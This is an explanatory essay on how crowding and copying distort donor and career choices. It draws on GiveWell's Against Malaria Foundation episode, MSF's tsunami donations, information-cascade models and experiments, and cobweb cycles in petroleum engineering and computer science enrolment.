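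The correction came about three months after the FDA's authorisation. It was prompted by RECOVERY's result, as seeing so many other trials had not stopped people from starting more. By then, much of the planned excess enrolment had not happened. The 104 smaller trials had planned to enrol about 75,000 people, but among 112 COVID-19 trials of all kinds that reported their progress by early July, half had recruited less than 15% of their target. Most patients who did join a trial that was too small could not join a better one later, because they had recovered or died.

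### The Against Malaria Foundation

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for insecticide-treated bed nets in poor countries. In late 2011, GiveWell named it the best charity for donors, and over the next two years tracked $10.6 million in donations resulting from its recommendation. In November 2013, GiveWell stopped recommending further donations because AMF had not yet committed most of the money. AMF had funded one distribution of about $1 million, in Malawi.

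GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* (2013) explains how AMF's success caused the delay. Before the ranking, AMF worked with other charities on distributions of up to 270,000 nets. By late 2013 it could afford about 4 million, and distributing that many required working with governments, which could often turn to much larger funders instead. AMF also asked its partners for unusually detailed data and generally preferred to pay only for nets, leaving others to cover shipping and distribution. A planned distribution in Sierra Leone fell through in September 2013.

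GiveWell believed that the world's supply of nets over the previous couple of years had been too small to protect everyone at risk, so AMF was limited by its ability to reach agreements, not by a lack of need. A few million dollars more would have forced AMF to find more partners without making it much more attractive to them. But GiveWell thought that $30–40 million might have helped, because AMF could then have supplied a whole country on its own. If so, the value of another dollar fell over the range that GiveWell's donors could reach and might have risen again beyond it.

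AMF disagreed that it had too much money. It said it could easily find people who needed nets, and could have distributed all the nets it could buy if it had tolerated high rates of theft. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, also kept AMF on its list. It acknowledged in *Thought the question of the most effective charity was settled?* (2013) that AMF had spent less than a tenth of the more than $12 million it had received in two years, but noted that AMF reported talks about distributions worth $40 million. *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) adds that the two organisations disagreed less than it seemed, since both thought the nets were valuable and the main remaining question was how long a donor should be prepared to wait.

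GiveWell took two years to change its advice. In 2011 it knew that its ranking would bring the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) much more money but didn't foresee that AMF would need a different kind of partner to spend it. By its 2012 review it had noticed the risk and judged it fairly minor. Individual donors were even less likely to notice the risk, because they could see the ranking but not the state of AMF's negotiations.

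Once GiveWell changed its advice, it could steer new donations but not the money AMF already held. GiveWell tracked $17.36 million in donations to its top charities in 2013. AMF received 12–14% of this and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, received about 60%, although $5 million in matching funds explains part of the difference.

AMF did spend the money. During 2014 it finalised several distributions in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and that December GiveWell listed it as a top charity again. AMF later worked on a much larger scale. GiveWell (2021) reports that, on its recommendation, an anonymous donor gave AMF $20 million for its 2022–23 work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, almost twice the total that AMF had struggled to spend in 2013.

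GiveWell described the donations as "delayed (not wasted)" and did not regret the original recommendation. This seems fair, though delay can still do harm, since a net hung in 2014 came too late for a child who caught malaria in 2012. But nets were getting cheaper, so the same money could buy more of them later. GiveWell also hoped the extra money would push AMF to learn to work on a larger scale. AMF eventually did, though it might have grown anyway, more slowly and with less money unspent.

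### Médecins Sans Frontières and the tsunami

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, people around the world gave money within days. By 4 January, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) estimated that it had received more than €40 million for the disaster, enough to cover the likely cost of its immediate emergency work. It therefore stopped accepting donations earmarked for the tsunami and publicised the decision widely, according to its *Asian tsunami three months financial overview*.

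Within about ten days, MSF told donors that it had enough money, far sooner than GiveWell did with AMF, because it could compare donations with its own budget. Many donors gave anyway. Donations reached about €100 million after three months, and more than half of that came in after MSF's early count. Some of it may already have been on its way, because the count covered only online gifts and direct bank deposits.

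The limit came partly from the donors' instructions. MSF was working in more than 70 countries and could have used more money in Sudan, where war had devastated Darfur. But MSF said it had an ethical duty to spend tsunami donations on tsunami relief, so MSF Hong Kong (2005) asked the public to give to its worldwide relief fund instead.

Charities that planned different work had room for very different sums, so MSF's announcement did not mean that tsunami relief as a whole had too much money. The American Red Cross had raised about $150 million when it announced that it would stop at $400 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough*. Still, Godoy (2005), in *TSUNAMI IMPACT*, reported from Paris that January a growing feeling that the tsunami should not draw money away from other people in need.

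Patrice Pagé, the director of MSF Canada, put MSF's worldwide tsunami donations at $150 million and called the decision to tell donors that MSF had enough "controversial", even inside the organisation. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, also reports that MSF had only $25 million when it made the announcement, but MSF's own notices from the time give more than €40 million. A year after the disaster, MSF said that the donations had helped people in other crises as well as the tsunami's victims. AMF had much less freedom to move its money, because it had promised the public that their donations would buy only nets.

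## Copying other people's choices

Donors who gave to the Against Malaria Foundation because GiveWell recommended it were acting on a common signal, and would have given the same amount if nobody else had read the recommendation. A donor who gave because so many others were giving was instead treating other people's choices as evidence about the charity.

When thousands of donors act on the same signal, they leave less useful work for the next dollar to fund. Donors who copy others are attracted by the crowd, so a cause can keep growing simply because it is popular. Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in *Observational Learning*, used a restaurant experiment to separate the effect of copying from the effect of drawing attention to a dish. Showing customers a list of the five most popular dishes raised demand for those dishes by 13 to 18% on average. Merely mentioning dishes as examples had no comparable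 effect.

### How a cascade starts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model and published it the same year.

Suppose one of two causes, A and B, is better, and at first each is equally likely to be that one. People choose in turn. Each has private evidence, such as a conversation with a researcher, that points to the better cause 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people chose but not why. For now, crowding doesn't matter.

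The first person has only their own evidence, so they follow it and join, say, A. The second person can infer from this choice that the first person's evidence favoured A. If their own evidence also favours A, they join A. If it favours B, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss a coin.

The third person sees that the first two chose A. The first one's evidence certainly favoured A and the second one's probably did, which makes A 75% likely to be the better cause. If the third person's own evidence favours B, the probability falls to 57%, which is still more than half, so they join A anyway. This is an information cascade, a run of choices in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose earlier.

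The fourth person knows that the third would have joined A in any case, so they learn nothing from that choice. This leaves them in the same position as the third person, and they join A too. The hundredth person sees 99 people in A but should be no more confident than the third person, who was 75% confident. When the hundredth person joins, the crowd grows, but the next person learns nothing from their choice.

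If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. This rarely goes on for long:

| People who have chosen | Cascade on the better cause | Cascade on the worse cause | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |

About one cascade in four therefore leads people to the worse cause. Someone choosing alone would be right 70% of the time, so watching any number of other people raises a newcomer's accuracy by only about five percentage points. Three people who compared their evidence and took a majority vote would be right 78% of the time, more often than a cascade of a thousand people. A hundred people who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong, but in a cascade most people's evidence is never shared.

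The result also depends on the order in which people happen to arrive. If the first two people have evidence for A and the next two have evidence for B, everyone ends up in A, but if the same four people arrive in reverse, everyone ends up in B. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which separate groups of people downloaded songs after seeing what others in their group had chosen. The popularity rankings in different groups had little in common.

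In Banerjee's version, people choose from a range of options, only one of which gives any reward. Some people have no evidence, and those who do can't tell whether it is perfectly accurate or worthless. Copying an earlier choice exactly has some chance of being right, but choosing something close to it has almost none. Many people can therefore choose the same wrong option even when they have many to choose from.

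### Leaders, reversals and rejections

A slightly better-informed leader can make a cascade less reliable. If the first person's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second person will always defer to the first, and so will everyone after them. The crowd's choice then depends on one piece of evidence and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when everyone is equally well informed. A leader who is right 95% of the time would make the crowd more reliable. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges spoke before they knew what their seniors thought.

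Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose a thousand people have followed one another into A, and someone then publishes a single finding in favour of B that is as reliable as one person's private evidence. Confidence in A drops to 57%, so the next person's choice again depends on their own evidence. An adviser's change of mind, such as 80,000 Hours' shift of focus to AI in 2025, can therefore redirect many followers if they had little other evidence.

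People can copy refusals too. In a study of kidney transplants that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down. Similarly, if the first two people to look into a cause reject it, the next fifty may pass it over without relying on their own judgement, even if it is a good cause. The small number of people working on a cause is therefore much weaker evidence of a hidden flaw if most people stayed away because others had.

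### When followers crowd each other

In the cascade model, an option is worth the same however many people have already chosen it. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when an option becomes less valuable as more people choose it. In one version of the model, choosing the better option is worth 1 and choosing the worse one is worth 0, but each person loses k for every earlier person who made the same choice. Someone who believes there is a probability q that A is better expects q − k × (people in A) from joining A and (1 − q) − k × (people in B) from joining B. They will therefore join A if 2q − 1 is greater than k times A's lead in headcount.

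Even someone who is certain that A is better will choose B once A's lead exceeds 1/k, which is ten people if k is 0.1. So a herd must stop if the loss from crowding can eventually exceed what the better option is worth. If that loss is capped at a low enough level, a herd can last forever, as it does in the original model.

People may still ignore their own evidence after a herd ends. Suppose k is 0.5 and private evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two people have evidence for A and join it. The third person then goes to B, whatever their evidence, because A is two ahead. The fourth person has evidence for A and joins it, and anyone watching should now be 93% sure that A is better. From then on, everyone who finds A two ahead goes to B, and everyone who finds it one ahead goes to A, even if their own evidence favours B. Their choices alternate forever and reveal nothing about their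 evidence. An outsider who saw people dividing almost evenly between A and B might think they were judging for themselves, when they were only responding to crowding.

Eyster and colleagues show that people eventually learn which option is better if crowding can grow heavy enough to break any herd and each extra person's effect on it shrinks towards zero. The balance between the options then shifts too gradually to keep skipping over the range in which a person's own evidence decides their choice.

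Two causes with logarithmic returns satisfy both conditions, because a newcomer's choice depends on the ratio of the headcounts, which one more person barely changes in a large field. Suppose A and B have 100 people each and one of them is three times as productive as the other. The first two newcomers have evidence for A and join it. A newcomer with evidence for B still thinks A is 70% likely to be the more productive cause, so they expect a productivity of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 from A and 1.6 from B. Because A's expected productivity is 1.5 times B's, they join A unless it already has more than 150 people. Nearly fifty newcomers in a row will therefore join A regardless of their own evidence, after which evidence matters again. In the long run, people learn which cause is better and three quarters of them work in it, which is also the best split.

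A small penalty for crowding can greatly improve what people eventually learn. If private evidence is right two thirds of the time and there is no crowding penalty, an observer can never become more than 80% sure of either option. With a penalty (k) of 0.1, observers end up at least 96% sure of one of them, and with a penalty of 0.01, at least 99.6% sure. But the smaller the penalty, the more people must pick the same option before anyone picks the other, so learning may take much longer, and many careers could go to the wrong cause in the meantime.

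This correction works only if newcomers see the current headcounts and care about them. People who join whichever cause an adviser calls best, without checking how crowded it is, will behave as if crowding didn't matter. Eyster and colleagues cite two experiments on how strongly people respond when it does. An internet experiment by Drehmann and colleagues found that congestion costs shortened runs of identical choices only modestly. In a laboratory study by Owens, players responded strongly to the effect of other people's choices on their own pay.

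### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the basic model with two urns. Participants didn't know which urn the experimenters were using. They took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from it and publicly guessing which urn it was, and they earned money if they were right. When the early guesses matched, later participants could sensibly follow them whatever ball they saw. Such a cascade formed in most rounds where the early draws made one possible.

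It is hard to tell from matching guesses whether players copied each other, because a player whose own ball agrees with the crowd will make the same guess either way. Copying is easier to detect when the ball and the crowd disagree. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested experimentally whether players were weighing the evidence, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better than weighing the evidence did.

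*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and similarly found that most players failed to follow others when doing so was the better choice. A player who wants to be right as often as possible should go against their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against it were worse than two to one.

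Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, agreed with Weizsäcker about the direction of the error but thought Weizsäcker had exaggerated its size. Weizsäcker had used the data to estimate how reliable the signals were, although the players had been told the true figures. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the true figures to a very similar collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Players followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was better. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid in the first situation and 93% in the second. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the three researchers found hardly any bias towards people's own signals.

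These experiments count against the idea that people naturally follow the crowd. Giving slightly more weight to one's own evidence also helps those who choose later. In the two-cause cascade, if everyone whose own evidence cancelled out the evidence from earlier choices followed their own instead of tossing a coin, the crowd would settle on the better cause 84% of the time instead of 75%.

People choosing careers may copy each other more than participants in the standard experiments, who guess which urn a ball was drawn from. Those participants know how good everyone's evidence is and see every earlier choice. A newcomer to a cause may assume that earlier entrants knew much more, and will seldom meet the people who considered it and decided against it. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck recreated the second problem by telling players how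 many people had invested before them but not how many had declined. Forty entrants are much stronger evidence for a cause if only forty people considered it than if four hundred did.

### Herding among aid donors

Frot and Santiso (2009), in *Herding in Aid Allocation*, looked for herding among governments and international bodies that give aid to developing countries. For each recipient country, they calculated the share of its donors that had increased their aid. They compared this with the share of increases across all recipients in the same period, to account for general rises and falls in aid budgets. They then subtracted the variation expected by chance if donors acted independently.

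Over three-year periods, the remaining herding was about 11 percentage points. If half of all changes in aid were increases, the average recipient would see 61% of its donors move in the same direction, instead of 50%. Measured yearly, herding was about 6 points, but yearly figures include many small changes that may not reflect real decisions. Frot and Santiso found no significant herding among multilateral bodies, which pool money from many governments.

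Donors can move together without copying. After the 2004 tsunami, the share of donors increasing their aid to Indonesia, the Maldives, Sri Lanka and Thailand jumped from about half to about 80%, because they were responding to the same disaster. Frot and Santiso therefore left out humanitarian aid, food aid and debt relief. They also estimated how much of the herding was due to wars, natural disasters, regime changes, foreign interventions and newly independent states. Removing these effects reduced the estimated herding only from 11.2 points to 10.6.

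Frot and Santiso suspect that copying and strategic motives explain much of the rest. This is plausible, but donors may also move together because they read the same reports, attend the same summits and respond to events that the study didn't measure. There is good evidence that donors move together, but the evidence that they do so by copying is weaker, and the more direct part of it is anecdotal. In research that Frot and Santiso cite on aid to non-governmental organisations, donor staff explained how they had picked a partner: "we know other foundations trust Organization X, so we went straight there".

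When many donors choose the same cause, for whatever reason, they can do harm if the recipient has limited capacity. So many donors began funding rural water supply in Kenya that the ministry responsible couldn't cope with the paperwork. Both the donors and the Kenyan government later called the aid a disaster.

### Deferring to advisers and funders

A newcomer choosing a cause may hear that a career adviser, a large funder and an experienced friend all favour the same one. Suppose each of the three is right 80% of the time about which of two causes is better. If they reached their views independently, the newcomer can be 98% sure that they are right. If the funder and the friend both took their view from the adviser, the newcomer should be only 80% sure, even though the recommendations sound the same in both cases.

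If five hundred people join a field because one organisation ranked it first, their choices add no evidence that the field is a good choice beyond that organisation's judgement. If one funder pays for most of the jobs in a field, the number of people working in it may be evidence of little more than that funder's opinion. Donors who gave millions to the Against Malaria Foundation on GiveWell's advice had added no evidence to GiveWell's assessment. Giving What We Can gave other donors a second judgement to consider when it looked at the same charity in 2013 and kept recommending it.

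Deference is still often the right choice. 80,000 Hours points out that donors can each specialise in a different area, such as health, and tell one another about the best opportunities there. The group then knows far more than it would if every donor investigated everything. Suppose an adviser who has spent years comparing two causes is right 85% of the time and a newcomer is right 70% of the time. When they disagree, the adviser is right 71% of the time, so the newcomer should follow the advice.

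Someone who takes the advice against their own evidence misleads the people who choose next, who see one more person in the recommended cause and can't tell that this person's evidence favoured the other one. The follower can prevent this by also telling people what their own evidence suggested. The follower should also be only 71% confident in the recommended cause, however many others have taken the same advice.

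A crowd following good advice looks the same as one caught in a cascade, so a newcomer can't tell which it is from its size. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, avoided this problem by measuring what people believed as well as what they chose. People who have chosen a cause could similarly ask one another what they had concluded before they heard the popular view. In the two-cause model, the majority of 21 honest answers would identify the better cause about 97% of the time, even if all 21 people had ignored their own evidence when they chose. Deference was probably justified if most of them had independently favoured the recommended cause. If they had been evenly split or had leaned the other way, the crowd was probably relying on a few early choices.

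How people react to bad news is another clue. People who defer to an adviser with strong evidence have little reason to change their choice after one modest contrary finding. If the adviser was 95% likely to be right, a contrary finding of a kind that is right 70% of the time lowers this only to 89%. In a cascade, the same finding would be enough to make newcomers choose differently. This clue is less reliable than asking people directly, because people may also keep their choice out of loyalty or fear of disapproval.

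People who have spent years in a field are hard to learn from by asking, because they have usually absorbed the adviser's reasons and may no longer remember what they first thought. The most useful people to ask are those who studied the cause before the adviser recommended it and those who studied it but chose a different one.

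## Training delays and the cobweb cycle

Someone who judges a field independently and checks how many people work in it can still badly misjudge how crowded it will be when they enter. A student who chooses engineering at 18 will look for a job at 22. They will compete mainly with others who chose engineering at about the same time, none of whom were included in the number of working engineers when the student chose.

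Economists describe the effect of training delays with the cobweb model, in which shortages and surpluses alternate because people choose their training based on current conditions but enter the field years later.

### How a shortage turns into a surplus

Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 graduates a year at a starting salary of $80,000, and at that salary 1,000 students a year choose to train for it. Training takes k years. Students assume they will earn what graduates earn now.

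Let s be the number of extra students who start training when pay rises by $1,000, and d the number of extra graduates it takes to lower pay by $1,000. Suppose s is 8 and d is 10. One year, 900 people graduate instead of the usual 1,000. The shortage of 100 raises pay by 100/10 × $1,000 = $10,000, so 8 × 10 = 80 extra students start training. When they graduate k years later, the surplus of 80 pushes pay $8,000 below normal. As a result, 64 fewer students than normal start training, and after another k years there is a shortage of 64 graduates.

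In general, a gap of g people moves pay by g/d, which moves later entry by s × g/d in the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the gap by −s/d. The minus sign turns every shortage into a surplus and every surplus into a shortage, and the ratio s/d determines whether the swings shrink or grow:

| Years after the first shortage, if training takes four | s/d = 0.8 | s/d = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | shortage of 100 | shortage of 100 |
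| 4 | surplus of 80 | surplus of 120 |
| 8 | shortage of 64 | shortage of 144 |
| 12 | surplus of 51 | surplus of 173 |
| 16 | shortage of 41 | shortage of 207 |

If the ratio is exactly 1, the same shortage returns forever. Above 1, the swings grow until something outside the model stops them, such as universities running out of places. The swings are most likely to grow when students' choices depend heavily on pay and employers would hire few extra graduates even at lower salaries.

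In this version of the model, the length of training affects only the timing of the cycle. Shortages recur every eight years in a profession that requires a four-year degree, and every four years in one that requires a two-year course.

### From farms to universities

The model began in agriculture, where farmers must decide how much to produce before they know the price. On a graph of price against quantity, lines joining one season to the next spiral around the point where supply equals demand, like a spider's web. The economist Nicholas Kaldor named the model the cobweb theorem in 1934, and Mordecai Ezekiel set it out at length in *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938). Pig farming was a popular example because Arthur Hanau had already documented regular swings in German pig prices.

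Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler objected in 1935 that pig farmers considered several years of prices rather than assuming the latest price would last. The growing swings in the table depend on students who look only at the latest pay. Suppose students instead expect pay to be halfway between what they expected before and what they see now. With s/d at 1.2, a shortage of 100 then leads to a surplus of 60, a shortage of 6 and almost nothing after that.

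In 1971 Richard Freeman applied the model to universities, arguing that pay, employment and enrolment in technical professions would rise and fall in cycles because students spend years learning the work. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied it to engineering. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, describe engineering as the prime example of this pattern.

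Freeman's model offered a new way to think about complaints that a country was short of engineers. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the American space effort greatly increased demand for engineers and physicists. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow and William Capron explained that shortages of this kind occur when demand rises faster than the market can adjust. Freeman's model added what happens once the students attracted by the shortage all graduate.

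### Students who look ahead

The main objection to the cobweb model is that it assumes students never learn from earlier cohorts. Students who enroll when pay is high always graduate when it is low, and the next cohort makes the same mistake. Anyone who noticed the pattern could do well by enrolling during a slump, and if enough people did so, the pattern would disappear.

John Muth built an alternative on this point in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). Under rational expectations, people's forecasts match, on average, what the best available model of the market would predict. Their forecasts can still be wrong, but not in a way they could have foreseen.

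Rational students would ignore the shortage of 100 in the first example, because it came from one small graduating class and doesn't help predict pay in four years' time. The usual 1,000 would enrol, so the cycle would never start.

If demand rises permanently, rational students should respond, but less than naive students would. Suppose 1,000 graduates a year could now earn $90,000 instead of $80,000, with s and d still at 8 and 10. The extra $10,000 leads 80 more naive students to enrol, which lowers pay to $82,000 when they graduate. Enrolment in the next round is only 16 above the original 1,000, then 67 above it in the round after, and it slowly settles at about 44 above. Rational students foresee that their own numbers will lower pay, so about 44 more enrol from the start and earn about $85,600.

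People in experiments do learn something like this. In 1989 the economist C. P. Wellford ran twelve sessions of a cobweb market, each with five participants and thirty periods. Prices moved towards the rational outcome even in markets where the naive model predicted growing swings, although they varied more there than in the stable markets. Students rarely choose a degree twice, so they have to learn from older students' experience, which they can do only if they hear about it.

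In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) tested the forward-looking view on American engineers. In their model, employers' demand depends on the price of engineering services and on outside forces, and students choose engineering based on their career prospects in it. Enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to those prospects. A version of the model in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the data reasonably well.

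Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidise engineering degrees ahead of demand unless they have better information about the future than students and employers do. Their results make it hard to argue that engineering students simply follow today's salaries. But their model's reasonable fit does not show that every student looks ahead, because current pay is often a fair guide to future pay. Naive and forward-looking students will therefore often make the same choice, and both will respond strongly when salaries rise.

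### Why cycles survive without naive students

A profession can still swing between shortage and surplus even if its students forecast as well as anyone could. Suppose a boom raises what 1,000 graduates could each earn by $10,000, with an even chance of ending within four years. Rational students allow for both possibilities, and about 22 extra enrol. If the boom lasts, graduates earn about $7,800 more than the old salary. If it ends, there are 22 too many graduates and they earn about $2,200 less than the old salary. Half of such booms will therefore be followed by a surplus.

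The best way to tell the two theories apart is to look at how people who start training in good years fare when they finish. In the naive model they always finish in a bad year, whereas in the rational model they are sometimes unlucky, but not on average.

Long careers also keep cycles going. Rosen, Kevin Murphy and José Scheinkman showed in *Cattle Cycles* (1994) that herds would rise and fall even if ranchers had perfectly rational expectations, because of the three-year life cycle of beef cattle. Past hiring affects a profession for much longer. If it hires thousands of people in one decade and hardly anyone in the next two, many of its members will retire together, leaving a shortage that began with hiring decisions thirty or forty years earlier.

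### The boom in petroleum engineering

Oil companies hired many American petroleum engineers in the 1970s and 1980s and few in the years that followed. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, report that job openings began to outnumber graduates around 2002 because the large older generation was retiring, even though the workforce was not growing. A spike in oil prices then made companies explore fields that had been too expensive before.

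Starting salaries in petroleum engineering rose from about $73,000 in 2003 to about $99,000 in 2013, both in 2014 dollars. Universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in the field in 2003 and 1,383 in 2015. Lynn and colleagues also report 1,688 for the academic year 2014–15 and don't explain the difference. The exact increase is therefore uncertain, but the number rose more than fivefold by either figure. Much of the growth came between 2008 and 2011, when the annual number of degrees rose from 521 to 1,030.

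These figures suggest that s is large. Lynn and colleagues estimate that each 1% rise in average pay between 2003 and 2013 came with a 2.4% or 5.7% rise in employment, depending on which government survey they used. They advise caution about both estimates, because the profession is small and the surveys disagree about its size in 2003. The estimates also include engineers who moved from other specialities, and they don't measure d, so they can't show whether petroleum engineering was stable or unstable in the cobweb model.

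The number of first-year students rose by 55%, from 1,388 in autumn 2011 to 2,153 in autumn 2012, and some professors expected a surplus of graduates. In a 2013 editorial called "Déjà Vu All Over Again", Daniel Hill and Stephen Holditch, the head and former head of the department at Texas A&M University, warned that the country would soon produce more than 2,000 graduates a year. They compared the rush with one in the 1980s.

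Their department and the one at the University of Texas at Austin, historically the two largest, had limited their growth. Freeman and Salzman note that this had little effect, because other universities admitted the students instead. Pennsylvania State University went from 184 petroleum undergraduates in 2010 to 860 in 2014 and at one point had about 100 students for every member of the teaching staff. Many public universities could not turn away applicants who met their published requirements, even when programs were overcrowded.

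Oil prices began to collapse in the second half of 2014. About 95% of that year's graduates had found jobs in the industry, but only two thirds of the 2015 graduates did. Student numbers barely moved at first. JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* (2018), an article in the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, gives counts by Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University who surveyed petroleum departments every year:

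| Autumn | Undergraduates in US petroleum engineering programmes |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 11,474 |
| 2015 | 11,069 |
| 2016 | 8,712 |
| 2017 | 6,263 |

First- and second-year petroleum engineering students leave quickly when jobs disappear, but third- and fourth-year students tend to stay because they have already completed much of the degree, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Universities therefore awarded a record 2,550 bachelor's degrees in the field in 2017, three years after oil prices began to fall. A student who enrolled in autumn 2014, after a year in which oil mostly cost over $100 a barrel, graduated in 2018. By then the price had fallen to $26 and recovered to about half its old level.

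### How well the cobweb fits

The boom in petroleum engineering had most of the features of a cobweb cycle, including high pay, a rush of students and a surplus of graduates several years later. However, a fall in oil prices ended the boom and turned the rapidly growing supply of graduates into a surplus. Starting salaries were still rising in 2013, and nearly every 2014 graduate found work.

Even so, the oil price may have exposed an overshoot that was coming anyway. Heinze told JPT that universities were already on course to produce more graduates than the industry could have hired even with oil at $100. If he was right, students made an avoidable mistake, as the naive model predicts; otherwise, most of them took a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

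The timing of earlier booms counts against the simple model. Training a petroleum engineer takes four or five years, so the model predicts a peak every eight to ten years. The actual peaks in bachelor's degrees came in 1958, 1983 and 2017, 25 and 34 years apart. Rare surges in the oil price and the retirement of whole generations explain these gaps much more easily. Heinze and his co-authors found that enrolment and degrees followed oil and gas prices with a lag of about two and a half years.

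Students would have found it hard to look ahead, since official forecasts were also wrong. Until its 2008 edition, the government's occupational handbook predicted that employment of petroleum engineers would fall. A student who believed this in 2005 would have missed the highest starting salaries in engineering. The 2014–15 edition predicted 26% growth over ten years, just as the boom was ending, and the next edition cut this to 10%.

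Enrolling during a slump is also hard to time well. In early 2018 three professors told JPT that so many students had left that a shortage of graduates was likely, and one was urging good students to enter. Another expected demand for engineers to be very strong in two or three years. In 2020 the pandemic cut demand for fuel and discouraged students again. The shortage did come, but a student who relied on the forecast could easily have graduated too early to benefit.

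### Why students stayed away

Petroleum engineering enrolment kept falling even after the industry recovered, which suggests that students were not responding only to current pay. JPT's *Petroleum Engineering Continues To Drop, But There Is Talk of Better Times* reports a seventh consecutive yearly decline, although oil had passed $90 a barrel. By 2023 undergraduate numbers were about 75% below their 2014 level, according to Business Insider's *Undergrad enrollment in petroleum engineering has dropped 75%* (2023), even though the average petroleum engineering graduate earned 40% more than the average computer science graduate. Novik's *Big Oil's Talent Crisis* (2023) describes the smallest intake since before the fracking boom, despite plentiful jobs and soaring salaries.

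Part of the explanation is that higher oil prices no longer led to as much hiring. Companies were spending cautiously, automation had removed some of the work, and the engineers they had hired in the boom years were still young. Heinze pointed out that after earlier slumps, the industry had drawn on its surplus of graduates for years. A large class can therefore reduce the need for new engineers long after it graduates. The basic model leaves this out because it makes pay depend only on the size of the newest class.

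Students also worried about how long the work would last. One told the Wall Street Journal that people feared having no job in 10 or 20 years as the world moved away from oil. As Ryoo and Rosen's model supposes, they were considering their whole careers rather than this year's salary. Their forecast may still prove too pessimistic, and forward-looking students can enter or leave a field together if they all hear the same prediction. During the slump, one interviewee had given International Business Times the opposite explanation, that many applicants could not see past the layoffs even though they would graduate four or five years later.

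Enrolment has since begun to recover. JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs* describes students with several job offers and a 13% rise in first- and second-year numbers. Heinze thought word of mouth about jobs and internships was a big factor, which sounds more like the naive model. Hart Energy reports that first-year students at 22 universities around the world rose from 535 in 2022 to 745 in 2024. The peak in Heinze's data was 3,206, in 2015.

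Petroleum engineering now seems to have too few graduates. JPT's *From Classroom to Oil Patch* reports that Jennifer Miskimins, head of petroleum engineering at the Colorado School of Mines, compared about 600 graduates a year with roughly 1,200 openings. Companies can fill some of those openings with other kinds of engineers. But in *Energizing Tomorrow*, Miskimins points out that the generation of the 1970s and 1980s is retiring and many graduates of the recent boom have left the industry. Some of the people who trained during the surplus are therefore unavailable for the shortage that followed.

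A slump also makes the next shortage harder to fix. By 2019, the number of American campuses teaching the subject had dropped from 35 to 20, and the University of Texas and Texas A&M would struggle to expand fast enough by themselves. In the cobweb model, universities can always train everyone who wants to enroll. If departments close because of a surplus, the next shortage will last longer than the model predicts, because students who respond to it may have nowhere to study.

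### Computer science since 2025

Enrolment in American computer science programmes grew rapidly for about a decade and then fell. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges covering 97% of students, found declines at every level in autumn 2025. Undergraduate enrolment at four-year colleges fell by 8.1% to about 606,000, and graduate enrolment fell by 14.0% to about 190,000, according to the Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026).

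Computer science enrollment has continued to fall. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published in October, shows drops of 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. If the 12.4% drop holds for all four-year colleges, they have lost about a fifth of their computer science undergraduates in two years. The preliminary count covers fewer colleges than the final one, so the figures may change in January.

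Some students who have already started are leaving too. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0% of computer science students who began a bachelor's degree in 2024 were still in college the following autumn, compared with 93.1% of engineering students. The computer science rate was the lowest among the ten most popular subjects.

The graduate figures are a poor measure of how students see the job market. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), a report from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, found that the number of new full-time master's students in science, engineering and health fell by 10.0% in 2025, with a particularly large decline among those on temporary visas. Visas are less likely to explain the undergraduate fall, because international undergraduate enrolment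 as a whole rose by 3.2% that autumn, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

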